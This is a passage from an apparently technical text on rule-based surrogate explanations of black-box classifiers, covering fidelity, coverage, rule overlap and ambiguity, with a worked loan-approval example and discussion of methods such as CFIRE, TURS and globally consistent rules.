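A surrogate described in this more modest way can still be useful in an audit. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) use surrogate rules to help experts check whether a model's decisions make sense and find subgroups in which it makes errors. They stress that the surrogate is distinct from the black box, and they measure fidelity for each rule separately. An auditor can treat a rule as a hypothesis and test it with further queries, so a false rule takes up some time but need not lead to a false conclusion. A missing rule is more dangerous, because it gives the auditor nothing to test. The two-rule loan surrogate doesn't include employment, so the auditor would have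 to think of varying that feature unprompted.

### Surrogates as toy models

Scientists learn from models that they know to be false. The ideal gas model, for example, assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that short rule lists and small decision trees can play a similar role for non-experts. If so, a surrogate can help people understand the black box even if it is wrong about some inputs.

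Páez does not claim that surrogates are ordinary scientific idealizations, of which he considers two kinds. Galilean idealizations simplify a problem that is too hard to solve, and scientists hope to restore the missing detail later. A surrogate with all its detail restored would be the model it was meant to explain, which is close to Rudin's second premise. Aristotelian idealizations keep only the factors that make a difference. Surrogates do not meet this standard either, because many equally accurate surrogates can use different features (the Rashomon effect).

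Páez therefore judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. In his view, someone understands a black box if they can use it successfully and correctly answer questions about what would happen if an input were different. A useful surrogate must approximate the black box reasonably well, and tests with users must show that they can understand it. Researchers often omit such tests. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

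These conditions are weaker than Páez's account of understanding requires. The surrogate that uses savings accounts matches the black box on every applicant, and its three rules are easy to read, but someone who used it to work out how to get a loan would get the wrong answer. Páez acknowledges that a surrogate may not use the same features as the black box and that its correlations need further investigation. His reply answers the objection that a surrogate is sometimes wrong, provided users know roughly where it is wrong. It does not show that a surrogate gives correct what-if answers, because for that the surrogate must also match the black box on inputs that someone has deliberately changed.

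### Testing a rule inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test that includes changes to the black box's internals. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that can classify the rows of a new table without any further training. The user supplies some labeled rows along with the unlabeled ones, and the network predicts the missing labels. Biloš and colleagues looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of three such networks on 49 data sets. They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four criteria:

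1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's, averaged over the data sets.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
3. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of predicted classes is at least 0.8 on held-out data.
4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

The first and third criteria measure external fidelity. The second is weaker, since two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Only the fourth concerns how the network reaches its output.

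The rule for the network TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. At layer 9, the network assigns each labeled row an attention weight, which controls how much that row influences the row it is classifying. The rule adds up the weights for each class and picks the class with the largest total. It meets all four criteria on 40 of the 49 data sets. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the network's final internal representations of the labeled rows in each class, then assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. It meets all four criteria on 43 data sets.

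The vote is also the closest simple rule for the third network, Mitra, but Biloš and colleagues reject it because its accuracy is 4.5 points below the network's. No simple rule reproduces the outputs of the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers. The difference between TabPFNv2 and Mitra is less clear than it sounds, because Biloš and colleagues count the data sets on which TabPFNv2's rule passes but reject Mitra's rule based on its average accuracy. In a separate comparison over all 49 data sets, the vote's accuracy is on average 5.0 points below TabPFNv2's, a larger gap than Mitra's.

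Biloš and colleagues tested the vote by making all the attention weights at layer 9 of TabPFNv2 equal. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what the network would get by always choosing the most common class. Accuracy therefore depends on those weights, but the test doesn't show that the vote is all the network does. They note that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes. They also tried each rule on the other networks. The vote lost 39.5 points on TabICLv2, and the class-average rule lost 33.1 on TabPFNv2, so networks with similar accuracy can require very different rules.

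Even so, Biloš and colleagues say that their rules describe the networks' input-output behavior, not their internal computation. The rules can help predict failures. For example, replacing each value in a table by its rank destroys the distances that the class-average rule relies on, and this lowered TabICLv2's accuracy by 10.1 points on 24 data sets. But TabPFNv2's accuracy also fell by 8.0 points, so the failure alone does not identify the rule.

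Someone who can only query a network could try the same change to the table but could not apply the fourth criterion. Computing these rules requires access to the network's attention weights or internal representations, and the intervention requires changing them. More queries could not make up for this lack of access. For example, one program might count how many of I, D and J hold and approve the applicant if at least two do, while another checks the three approval rules in turn. Both programs give the same output for every possible applicant, so no query can reveal which one the lender runs.

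## Coverage: which inputs a rule speaks for

A rule describes the black box only on the inputs that satisfy its condition. The share of inputs that do so is the rule's coverage. For a set of rules *R* and a data set *D*, it is

$$\text{coverage}_D(R)=\frac{|\{x\in D: x\text{ satisfies at least one rule in }R\}|}{|D|}.$$

In the loan surrogate, the rule "I: approve" covers 55 of the 100 applicants and the rule "not D: reject" covers 40. Together they cover 80 rather than 95, because 15 satisfy both conditions. Coverage depends only on the rules' conditions, so an analyst can measure it on any number of inputs without querying the black box.

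### Coverage of the data and of the input space

Like fidelity, coverage depends on where the inputs come from. The two rules cover 80% of the original applicants but only 60% of those at the new branch. They cover six of the eight possible inputs, or 75%.

With numerical features the difference can be much larger. If there are 20 features and every record lies within the middle 90% of each one's possible range, a box spanning those middle ranges covers all the data but only 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of the input space. Conversely, the rule "income is at least $1 million" covers most of a scale that runs to $10 million but may cover no applicants.

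A lender that wants to know how many of its usual applicants the rules describe needs to measure coverage of the data. An auditor looking for odd behavior on rare inputs also needs to know how much of the input space the rules miss. If a feature has no upper limit, a share of the space has no clear meaning until the auditor chooses a distribution to draw inputs from.

### What the default leaves unexplained

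The surrogate rejects the 20 uncovered applicants by default. This matches the black box for 12 of them, but even for those 12 the only explanation is that neither rule applied.

Negating both rules gives a condition for the uncovered inputs, "D and not I". Adding "D and not I: reject" as a third rule would raise coverage to 100% without changing any output. The new rule would agree with the black box only 60% of the time, but the reader could see this. The uncovered region is harder to describe in larger rule sets. An uncovered input fails at least one predicate of every rule, so ten rules of three predicates each allow up to 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations of failed predicates.

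A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still leave many inputs uncovered. The three rules that exactly reproduce the lender's black box all assign "approve", so they cover only the 53 applicants it approves. The default correctly assigns "reject" to the other 47, but no rule explains why. Covering them would take three more rules, such as "not I and not D: reject".

Coverage can be high in practice. Lakkaraju and Caruana report 95 to 98% coverage for decision sets that approximate a neural network trained to diagnose depression. They say decision lists cover every input by design, since the final "else" applies to all remaining inputs.

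### Choosing rules with greedy set cover

A collection of local explanations, one for each existing applicant, would not be a global surrogate because, as with LIME, there would be no rule for choosing which explanation applies to a new applicant. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a lender that rejects an applicant and gives as the reason a credit history of no more than 10 years. Another applicant with a history shorter than 10 years might still get credit. The explanation may fit the first applicant, but it omits the conditions under which it holds.

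A local explanation in the form of a rule specifies which inputs it applies to, so an analyst can pool many such rules and choose a few that together cover the data. This is roughly how CFIRE builds its global rule sets. Finding the smallest such selection is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so the usual approach is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the rule covering the most uncovered inputs.

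In the loan example, suppose the pool contains every rule with one or two predicates about income and debt that agrees with the black box on at least 75% of the applicants it covers. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. "D: approve" covers 60 applicants, more than any other rule, so the algorithm adds it.
2. Among the 40 applicants who remain, "not D: reject" covers all 40, "not I: reject" covers 25 and "I: approve" covers 15. The algorithm adds "not D: reject".
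3. Nobody remains, so the algorithm stops.

The greedy algorithm does not always find the smallest set of rules that covers every input. Suppose one rule covers applicants 1 to 3, another covers 4 to 6 and a third covers 2 to 5. The algorithm takes the third rule first because it covers the most applicants, and must then add the other two, which would have been enough on their own. By a standard result, for *n* inputs the algorithm uses at most about ln(*n*) + 1 times the smallest possible number of rules.

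Another weakness is that the algorithm uses fidelity only to decide which rules enter the pool, then chooses among them by how many inputs they cover. The two rules above cover every applicant but agree with the black box on only 83, compared with 87 for the original surrogate. The next table shows which rules the algorithm chooses as the minimum fidelity rises.

| Minimum fidelity per rule | Rules chosen | Applicants covered | Agreement on covered applicants | Agreement on all 100, with "reject" as default |
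|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | "D: approve", "not D: reject" | 100 | 83% | 83 |
| 85% | "I and D: approve", "not D: reject" | 80 | 94% | 87 |
| 90% | "I and D: approve", "not I and not D: reject" | 65 | 100% | 87 |

Higher fidelity per rule comes with lower coverage because the algorithm has to use narrower rules. "Not D: reject" covers 40 applicants, and the black box approves five of them. All five have a high income, so adding "not I" removes every error, but it also removes ten applicants whom the black box rejects. An extra predicate can also lower fidelity. Adding "I" instead would leave 15 applicants and reduce fidelity from 87.5% to 67%.

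If *c* is the coverage of the rule set, the overall agreement rate is

$$c\times\text{agreement on covered inputs}+(1-c)\times\text{agreement of the default}.$$

For the original surrogate, overall fidelity is 0.80 × 0.9375 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.87. Reporting only fidelity on covered inputs would make the last row of the table look best, while reporting only coverage would make the first row look best. It is therefore better to report both, preferably with the default's agreement rate.

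### Minimum thresholds in hierarchical surrogate rules

Yuan and colleagues' method, hierarchical surrogate rules, applies greedy set cover to a much larger pool of candidate rules. They first divide each numerical feature into a few bins (by default low, medium and high) and train a random forest on the black box's outputs. Every node in the forest's trees gives a candidate rule, whose condition is the set of tests on the path from the root. The user sets a minimum coverage, a minimum fidelity and a maximum number of predicates. On each path, the algorithm keeps the first node that meets all three requirements and ignores everything below it. Yuan and colleagues prefer short rules that cover more inputs, even though deeper nodes might match the black box better.

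The greedy step then selects rules from this pool and drops any rule that would add less than 0.5% of the data the pool can cover. This avoids having many rules that each cover only a handful of records, but it leaves some small groups without a rule. Finally, the method arranges the chosen rules in a hierarchy, where rules that begin with the same predicates share a branch.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on neural networks and support vector machines trained on ten data sets. As they raised the minimum fidelity from 70% towards 90%, coverage eventually fell sharply on all ten. On the two-class data sets the number of rules also grew, because each rule covered fewer records. They also varied the minimum coverage of a single rule from 10 to 50 records, which had little effect except on the two data sets with seven classes.

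They also applied the same thresholds to a single surrogate tree. The algorithm discarded any path without a node that met the thresholds, so this tree also left some inputs uncovered, whereas an ordinary tree assigns every input to a leaf. With a minimum fidelity of 85%, the forest's rules often covered all the data with at most two predicates, while the tree needed longer conditions to reach similar coverage. The forest's rule sets were larger, with around 15 rules or fewer on nine of the ten data sets. These coverage figures appear to come from the records used to build the rules, so coverage of new records may be somewhat lower.

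### Credit rules without exceptions

Rudin and Shaposhnik in effect set the minimum fidelity at 100%. For each loan applicant, they look for a rule whose condition the applicant meets and for which the black box gave the same prediction to everyone in the past data who meets that condition. They call such a rule globally consistent and call the number of people it covers its support.

Finding the shortest such rule is another set cover problem, but here each predicate covers the people it excludes. Together, the predicates must exclude everyone with the opposite prediction. For a loan applicant with a high income and low debt, "I" (high income) excludes 37 of the 47 people whom the black box rejects, and "D" (low debt) excludes the other ten, so "I and D: approve" has no exceptions.

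Rudin and Shaposhnik tried this on a data set of 9,871 records from the credit-scoring company FICO, using several kinds of model trained on a random 75% of the records. With numerical features, the rules had 2.14 predicates and covered 1,020 people on average, but about a tenth of them covered 29 people or fewer. If a rule had no exceptions in a fresh random sample of 29 people, its true exception rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. For 1,020 people, the limit is 0.3%. Both limits are optimistic because the algorithm searched for rules without exceptions.

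In a separate experiment with yes/no features, allowing one more predicate than the minimum raised average support from 778 to nearly 1,100. Adding a predicate to a given rule can only shrink its region, but the algorithm can choose a different rule, and two lenient predicates can cover more people than one strict one.

Each of these rules still explains the prediction for only one applicant. Rudin and Shaposhnik suggest combining enough of them to cover most or all of a model's predictions, but leave this to future work. Two such rules could conflict on a new applicant but not on a past one, because both match the black box on the past applicants they cover.

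*Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) points out that on large data sets, short rules without exceptions often cover very few people or do not exist. Its method lets the user accept a fixed share of exceptions so that a rule can cover more people. A later version of this work, *An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support* (2025), gives an example from the FICO data in which a rule without exceptions covers 88 people and a rule with 82% fidelity covers 2,114. It argues that customers find the second kind of rule more convincing. That may be true, but roughly 380 of those 2,114 people got the opposite prediction, so the rule's condition cannot be the whole reason for anyone's result.

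### Assigning a default or staying silent

A surrogate can give no output for uncovered inputs instead of assigning them a default. Without its default, the loan surrogate would be right about 75 applicants, wrong about 5 and give no output for the other 20. Someone who only wants to predict the black box's decisions should prefer the default, which is right more often than not, but someone who reads the rules as explanations loses little without it, because it doesn't explain any decisions. A surrogate could also assign the default and mark it as a default.

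In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) treat an uncovered input as a reason to revise the surrogate. They borrow from constructive empiricism, a view in the philosophy of science that a theory must agree with everything observed so far but need not describe hidden causes. Their surrogate must therefore match the black box on every recorded observation, and its maintainer must update it when a new observation does not fit.

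The example black box is a neural network that assigns abalone, a kind of sea snail, to three classes from seven measurements. For each input, LIME picks up to three features that matter most to the network's output. The surrogate has a separate collection of boxes for each combination of features, and boxes within a collection never overlap. Every box has a lower and an upper limit on each of its features, both within the range of observed values. An abalone larger than any observed would therefore fall outside every box that uses size, whereas an ordinary rule such as "length is at least 60 mm" would cover it.

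Three kinds of failure trigger an update:

- If the combination of features is new, the algorithm creates a box that contains only the new input.
- If no box in the right collection contains the input, the algorithm tries to extend a box of the same class. It creates a new box if every extension would run into another one.
- If the box that contains the input has the wrong class, the algorithm breaks the box up and merges its observations into other boxes where it can.

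When two observations have the same values on the chosen features but different classes, the algorithm allows one more feature per box and rebuilds the surrogate from all the stored observations. In the loan example, a surrogate limited to income and debt would be rebuilt with a third feature as soon as it had seen one approval and one rejection among the 20 applicants whom the original rules leave uncovered. The new surrogate would use employment, which explains the difference, whereas a fixed default would keep rejecting all 20.

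After 4,177 observations, the abalone surrogate had 20 boxes, two of which contained a single observation. The surrogate agreed with the network on every observation, but the update procedure guarantees this, so the agreement is not evidence about new inputs. The update rate is a better guide because each observation was new to the surrogate when it arrived. Only 187 observations, or 4.5%, triggered an update. This figure includes the early observations, when the surrogate had few boxes.

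The method requires continued access to the black box. Even finding the right collection of boxes for an input means running LIME, which queries the network thousands of times. An auditor with this access can investigate every gap, which is impossible for an analyst with only a fixed set of past decisions.

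## Overlap: what happens when several rules apply

An input that satisfies several rules can have more than one explanation. If the rules all assign the same class, the surrogate outputs that class, and only the choice of explanation is unclear. If they assign different classes, the rules alone do not determine the output.

The three rules that exactly reproduce the lender's black box show the milder problem. An applicant with a high income, low debt and long employment satisfies "I and D: approve", "I and J: approve" and "D and J: approve". All three are correct, but someone who sees only the first may think this applicant has to keep their debt low to get the loan, when their income and employment would be enough.

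The two-rule surrogate has the more serious problem, because its rules conflict on the 15 applicants who have a high income but not low debt. A reader cannot tell from the two rules which decision the tie-breaking rule will pick for them. The surrogate agrees with the black box on 87 of the 100 applicants if it picks "reject" and on 82 if it picks "approve".

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) calls it positive overlap when rules that apply to the same input predict the same class, and negative overlap when they predict different classes. A single decision tree has neither. In a random forest, an input satisfies one rule from each tree, so rules from different trees can overlap.

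Rules that predict the same class can overlap extensively. *Explainable Machine Learning for Categorical and Mixed Data with Lossless Visualization* (2023) presents seven rules for recognizing poisonous mushrooms. The first covers 3,796 cases, or 97% of the poisonous ones. The other six cover 2,188 in total but add only 118 that the first rule misses. These rules never assign a mushroom to two classes, but many mushrooms match more than one rule.

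### Two measures of overlap

The pairwise overlap count takes every pair of rules, counts the inputs that satisfy both, and adds up the results:

$$\text{overlap}_D(R)=\sum_{i<j}|\{x\in D: x\text{ satisfies rules }i\text{ and }j\}|.$$

The count is 15 for the two-rule loan surrogate. It ignores classes, so it is also positive for the three exact approval rules, which never conflict. It also gives great weight to inputs that satisfy many rules, because an input that satisfies *k* rules adds *k*(*k* − 1)/2 to it, which is 3 for three rules and 45 for ten.

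*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* uses a measure that counts only conflicts. Ambiguity is the share of inputs for which the applicable rules assign more than one class:

$$\text{ambiguity}_D(R)=\frac{|\{x\in D:\text{ rules of more than one class apply to }x\}|}{|D|}.$$

The loan surrogate has an ambiguity of 15%, and the three exact rules have an ambiguity of 0. This measure doesn't count overlap between rules of the same class. Nine approval rules and one rejection rule on an input count the same as five of each, and the ambiguity stays at 15% whether the tie-breaking rule produces 87 agreements or 82. Uncovered inputs count as unambiguous, so deleting rules can improve the score just by lowering coverage. Among the 80 applicants the loan rules cover, 19% match conflicting rules.

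Both measures depend on the data. At the new branch, 30 of the 100 applicants have a high income but not low debt, so the same two rules have an ambiguity of 30%. A score of 0 may only mean that no input in the sample fell where the regions overlap. The analyst can check for overlap without data by comparing the rules' conditions. If every combination of feature values is possible, two regions are disjoint only when the rules contain incompatible tests on the same feature, such as "I" and "not I". The rules "I: approve" and "not D: reject" test different features, so their regions must overlap.

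### Each conflict means that at least one rule is wrong

Suppose an analyst checks each rule separately, counts the inputs in its region to which the black box assigns another class, and adds up these errors over all rules. Now take an input to which rules of *m* different classes apply. The black box assigns it one class, which can match at most one of the *m*. Each of the remaining classes comes from at least one rule, and that rule is wrong about this input. The input therefore adds at least *m* − 1 errors to the total, and since a conflict needs at least two classes,

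$$\text{errors}_D(R)\;\ge\;|D|\times\text{ambiguity}_D(R).$$

In the loan example, the rule "I: approve" is wrong about 10 applicants and "not D: reject" is wrong about 5. These 15 errors are the fewest possible, because at least one rule must be wrong in each of the 15 conflicts.

The bound applies to the rules, not to the surrogate's final output. A tie-breaking rule that always picked the right class would match the black box on all 15 of these applicants, but the rules would still contain 15 errors. Someone who reads the rules one at a time will encounter those errors.

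Two rules therefore cannot conflict if neither has an exception anywhere in the input space. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) defines a rule as globally consistent only if it has no such exceptions, whereas Rudin and Shaposhnik consider only past records. Checking the whole input space for exceptions is computationally hard in general. The 2022 paper reports that rules from Anchors, a widely used local method, and from a method that checks only past records often fail this test. A conflict reveals such a failure with little computation, because the conditions alone show that at least one of the two rules has an exception. Querying the black box on one input in the overlap then identifies at least one rule that is wrong there.

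### How the choice of tie-breaking rule changes the output

*Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2022) describes how three methods for building rule sets settle conflicts between rules. DRS follows the most accurate rule, as CFIRE does. IDS follows the rule with the highest F1 score, which also rises when a rule covers more of its class. The much older CN2 pools the inputs that the overlapping rules cover and picks the most common class. The table applies all three to the loan rules, along with the simple option of counting the black box's outputs within the overlap.

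| Tie-breaking rule | "I: approve" | "not D: reject" | Output for the 15 | Agreement on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 82% | 87.5% | reject | 87 |
| Highest F1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | approve | 82 |
| Pooled counts | 50 approvals in total | 45 rejections in total | approve | 82 |
| Majority within the overlap | 5 approvals | 10 rejections | reject | 87 |

The first three methods rely partly on applicants outside the overlap. "Not D: reject" has the higher accuracy only because the black box rejects all 25 applicants who have neither a high income nor low debt. With 10 such applicants instead of 25, the rule's accuracy would fall to 80% and the surrogate would approve the 15 applicants in the overlap, although nothing about them had changed. Ranking rules in this way also imposes a hidden order on a set that is supposed to be unordered.

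Counting outputs within the overlap avoids this, but it amounts to adding a third rule, "I and not D: reject". Many rules can produce many overlaps, some with hardly any data.

Another option is to average the rules' class probabilities. *RCProb* (2026) extracts rules from tree ensembles, and its rules overlapped substantially for both random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Averaging moderated the extreme probabilities of RC+, the earlier method RCProb builds on, but changed RCProb's own much less. It also makes the explanation of each prediction less direct, because the probability no longer comes from a single rule.

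### Why CFIRE's rules conflict

CFIRE shows how a method can produce many conflicts even though it tries to keep the classes apart. Müller and colleagues build the rules for each class separately, in four steps:

1. CFIRE takes the inputs that the black box assigns to the class and runs a local explainer on each. The explainer gives every feature a weight, and CFIRE keeps the features with more than 1% of the total weight.
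2. It looks for sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of these inputs. To limit their number, it keeps only sets that it cannot enlarge without losing some of the inputs they apply to.
3. For each set of features, it draws the smallest box around the inputs for which those features matter. If the box also contains inputs of other classes, a decision tree divides it into smaller boxes.
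4. A greedy set-cover algorithm selects boxes until they cover the inputs of the class.

CFIRE then combines the rules for all classes. It never compares the boxes for one class with those for another. Step 3 compares boxes only with individual inputs of other classes, so two boxes can intersect wherever the sample has no inputs. This step also allows some inputs of the wrong class in a box, because a tree that removed all of them might overfit. Different boxes can also use different features, so many are bound to intersect for the same reason that "I" and "not D" do.

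Müller and colleagues give an example with two rules for a neural network that predicts whether someone will donate blood. One predicts "no" for anyone who has donated between 250 and 4,250 in total. The other predicts "yes" if the total is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the last donation was between one and four months ago. Someone who has donated 2,000 in total and last donated three months ago satisfies both. CFIRE assigns the class of the rule with the higher accuracy on the sample. Müller and colleagues suggest also showing a reliability score where rules conflict, but acknowledge that this would not remove the conflict.

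### How often CFIRE's rules conflict in practice

*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, published in January 2026, measured how common such conflicts are. It used 700 small neural networks, 50 for each of 14 classification tasks. CFIRE explained each network once each with KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients as the local explainer. This produced 2,100 rule sets, which the study tested on new inputs. The table shows averages over 50 networks for some contrasting cases, with F1 measured against the networks' outputs.

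| Data set | Local explainer | Number of rules | F1 | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (credit scoring) | KernelSHAP | 23.3 | 0.87 | 79.3% |
| HELOC | LIME | 8.4 | 0.87 | 30.2% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | KernelSHAP | 2.4 | 0.74 | 88.4% |
| Ionosphere | LIME | 4.4 | 0.86 | 32.1% |
| Breastw (breast cancer) | KernelSHAP | 15.8 | 0.97 | 19.6% |
| Diggle | KernelSHAP | 9.6 | 0.85 | 2.3% |
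| AutoUniv (artificial data) | KernelSHAP | 22.7 | 0.43 | 58.5% |

The LIME and KernelSHAP rules for HELOC have the same F1, but the KernelSHAP rules have more than twice the ambiguity. F1 alone gives no reason to prefer the LIME rules, even though they are fewer and conflict far less. The error bound shows how poor the KernelSHAP rules are individually. On average, an input satisfies at least 0.79 rules that are wrong about it. With that many wrong rules, each rule could match the network on 90% of the inputs it covers only if an input satisfied about eight rules on average.

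Small rule sets can be ambiguous too. KernelSHAP produced only two or three rules for each Ionosphere network, yet nearly nine in ten inputs matched conflicting rules. In Müller and colleagues' original evaluation, only 2% of the Ionosphere networks received KernelSHAP rules that included every class and were more precise than chance. This is probably because the rules for both classes covered almost every input and the tie-breaking rule gave nearly all of them the same class.

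### Pruning the rules that rarely win

A rule can apply to many inputs without ever determining the output, because a more accurate rule always applies as well. Such a rule makes the surrogate longer and can create conflicts without affecting its predictions. The 2026 study therefore removes rules according to how often they win:

1. For each input in the sample used to build the rules, find the applicable rule with the highest accuracy and give it one win.
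2. Remove all rules with no wins, then all rules with at most one win, then at most two, and so on.
3. Stop before the surrogate's accuracy on the sample falls by more than a chosen tolerance, relative to its original accuracy.

At a tolerance of 0, the procedure removes only the rules that never win on the sample, so every sampled input keeps its winning rule and its output. A new input may still lose the only rule that applied to it.

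| Tolerance | Local explainer | Change in number of rules | Change in ambiguity | Change in F1 on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | KernelSHAP | −15.5% | −20.6% | −0.01% |
| 0 | LIME | −7.6% | −9.0% | −0.01% |
| 0 | Integrated Gradients | −4.6% | −5.4% | +0.05% |
| 0.05 | KernelSHAP | −45.4% | −47.0% | −0.04% |
| 0.05 | LIME | −36.6% | −31.7% | −0.06% |
| 0.05 | Integrated Gradients | −31.1% | −32.3% | −0.09% |

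At a tolerance of 0.05, F1 fell by about 1.5% on the original sample but hardly at all on new inputs, which suggests that many of the deleted rules described quirks of the sample. These changes are relative, so a 47% reduction would only lower an ambiguity of 79% to about 42%. The effects also varied widely between rule sets, and the standard deviation for ambiguity at this tolerance was more than 34 percentage points with each explainer.

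Pruning helped most on data sets such as HELOC, where ambiguity often fell by more than half. It changed little on small data sets such as Iris and Wine. Several tasks with large rule sets remained highly ambiguous, and on AutoUniv the ambiguity stayed between 30% and 50%. The study concludes that some tasks have inherently overlapping rule regions. That may be true, but pruning only deletes rules that CFIRE has already built, so its failure doesn't show that no better rules exist. The AutoUniv rules also matched the networks poorly before pruning, and inaccurate rules are more likely to conflict.

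Pruning cannot resolve a conflict between two useful rules. In the loan example, "I: approve" wins for the 40 applicants with a high income and low debt, and "not D: reject" wins for the 15 in the overlap and the 25 with neither feature. Each rule has 40 wins, so the procedure would have to remove both together. The default would then reject everyone and agreement would fall to 47, far below what a tolerance of 0.05 allows, so both rules stay and all 15 conflicts remain. Pruning with a nonzero tolerance also removes the rules with the fewest wins first, and these are often the rules for small groups.

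### Truly unordered rule sets

A learner can account for conflicts between rules while selecting them, rather than resolving the conflicts afterward. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) presents a method for this called TURS. Each rule assigns every class a probability equal to the share of inputs in the rule's region that belong to that class. TURS allows rules to overlap but favors sets in which overlapping rules assign similar probabilities. It normally learns from true labels, but an analyst could build a surrogate by training it on the black box's outputs instead.

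In the loan example, "I: approve" becomes "I: approve with probability 82%", and "not D: reject" becomes "not D: approve with probability 12.5%". If an input satisfies only one rule, TURS uses that rule's probabilities. If it satisfies several, TURS uses the class shares among all inputs that satisfy at least one of those rules. Together, the two loan rules cover 80 applicants, and the black box approves 45 of them, so TURS gives the 15 applicants who satisfy both rules a 56% probability of approval.

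This is a poor estimate, since the black box approves only a third of them. If the surrogate output the more likely class, it would approve all 15 and agree with the black box on 82 of the 100 applicants. The advantage of TURS is that it chooses the rule set that takes the fewest bits to describe both the rules and the classes of the data. If the rules gave an outcome probability *p*, describing that outcome takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so confident mistakes add many bits.

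With the original two rules, encoding the 80 covered applicants takes 32.5 bits. If the first rule becomes "I and D: approve", the overlap disappears and the total falls to 21.7 bits. The extra predicate adds only about one bit in Yang and van Leeuwen's scheme, so the method would select the longer rule. The new rule set makes the same decisions as the original surrogate with its better tie-breaking rule.

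Yang and van Leeuwen prove that such a penalty arises whenever overlapping rules disagree. Suppose two rules cover all inputs. Let *A* be the inputs that satisfy only rule 1, *B* those that satisfy only rule 2, and *C* those that satisfy both. Compared with a model that has separate probabilities for *A*, *B* and *C*, the expected extra cost of TURS is

$$P(A)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_A\|p_1)+P(B)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_B\|p_2)+P(C)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_C\|p_{1\cup2}).$$

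Here *p* with a subscript is the class probabilities in that region, and KL(*p*‖*q*) is the average extra log loss from predicting with *q* when the true probabilities are *p*. It is 0 only when *p* and *q* are the same.

For the 80 covered loan applicants, the three terms come to 11.6, 4.8 and 2.3 bits, or 18.7 in total. Most of these bits come from applicants outside the overlap, because TURS calculates each rule's probabilities over its whole region. The 15 applicants in the overlap lower the approval probability that "I: approve" gives to the 40 applicants whom the black box always approves. The three exact approval rules add no extra bits, because the black box approves everyone who satisfies any of them. TURS therefore permits harmless overlap between rules that predict the same class, which the pairwise count would penalize.

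A second theorem gives a minimum penalty, which grows with the share of inputs in the overlap and with the difference between the rules' probabilities. The theorem guarantees nothing if the overlap is very small or if the class probabilities vary a lot within each rule's region.

### How well TURS deals with conflict

The rules that TURS learns often overlap. In Yang and van Leeuwen's earlier experiments, the share of inputs covered by more than one rule ranged from 2% on a data set of iris flowers to 53% on one of artificial waveforms. The later version of the method produced no overlap on 8 of 31 data sets. On most of the other 23, overlapping rules had very similar class probabilities, but on three they differed noticeably more.

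Yang and van Leeuwen also tested whether it matters which rule is used in an overlap. For each input there, they used the probabilities of one applicable rule, picked at random. Across all data sets, this changed TURS's ROC-AUC by less than 0.01. (ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks inputs of one class above inputs of another, with 1 being perfect.) A single rule from a TURS overlap is therefore usually a fair summary of the model's prediction. The same test on CN2 produced larger changes.

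However, ROC-AUC is an average over all inputs and depends only on their ranking, so it can stay almost the same while some people near the threshold get a different class. Two rules with approval probabilities of 51% and 49% meet TURS's aim of similar probabilities, but they still conflict if the surrogate has to approve or reject. Two rules with probabilities of 60% and 99% both lead to approval, yet TURS penalizes their overlap. Similar probabilities also don't show which of two conditions is the reason for the output, so the first problem in this section remains.

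TURS predicts well for a set of readable rules. It had the best ROC-AUC on 11 of the 31 data sets, as did CN2, and usually came closer to the best method when it did not win. It did much better than IDS and DRS, which both penalize the size of overlaps regardless of whether the rules agree. Yang and van Leeuwen suggest that penalizing overlap too strictly may harm prediction, but the methods also differ in other ways. IDS typically produced about seven rules with two predicates each, which may be too few for many of the tasks.

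The newer version handles exceptions poorly. Suppose a loan surrogate contains "I: approve" and the narrower rule "I and not D: reject". Everyone who satisfies the second rule also satisfies the first, so the combined region is just that of "I: approve", where the probability of approval is 82%, and the exception never has any effect. The 2022 version instead used the narrower rule's probabilities, which would correctly make rejection the more likely outcome. A short general rule can then coexist with its exceptions, but a reader of the general rule must check whether an exception applies.

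Yang and van Leeuwen reject estimating separate probabilities within each overlap, partly because overlaps often contain too little data. This objection is weaker for surrogates, because an analyst who can query the black box can generate more inputs that satisfy both rules, much as Bastani and colleagues generate inputs for the lower branches of their trees. The analyst could then report the overlap as a rule of its own, but this would make the surrogate longer. *RuleMatrix* (2018) similarly notes that rules that never overlap need no tie-breaking but are usually much more complex. It is unknown whether readers find overlapping rules easier to understand, since Yang and van Leeuwen measure complexity by counting rules and predicates, and in 2022 they left a study with domain experts to future work.

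## Why short, consistent explanations cannot always cover every input

CFIRE's rules conflict partly because CFIRE never compares the rules for one class with those for another. A method that did compare them could avoid conflicts, but it could not also guarantee every sampled input an explanation free of superfluous conditions. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) prove this in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* for methods that have access to the black box's outputs only for a sample of inputs.

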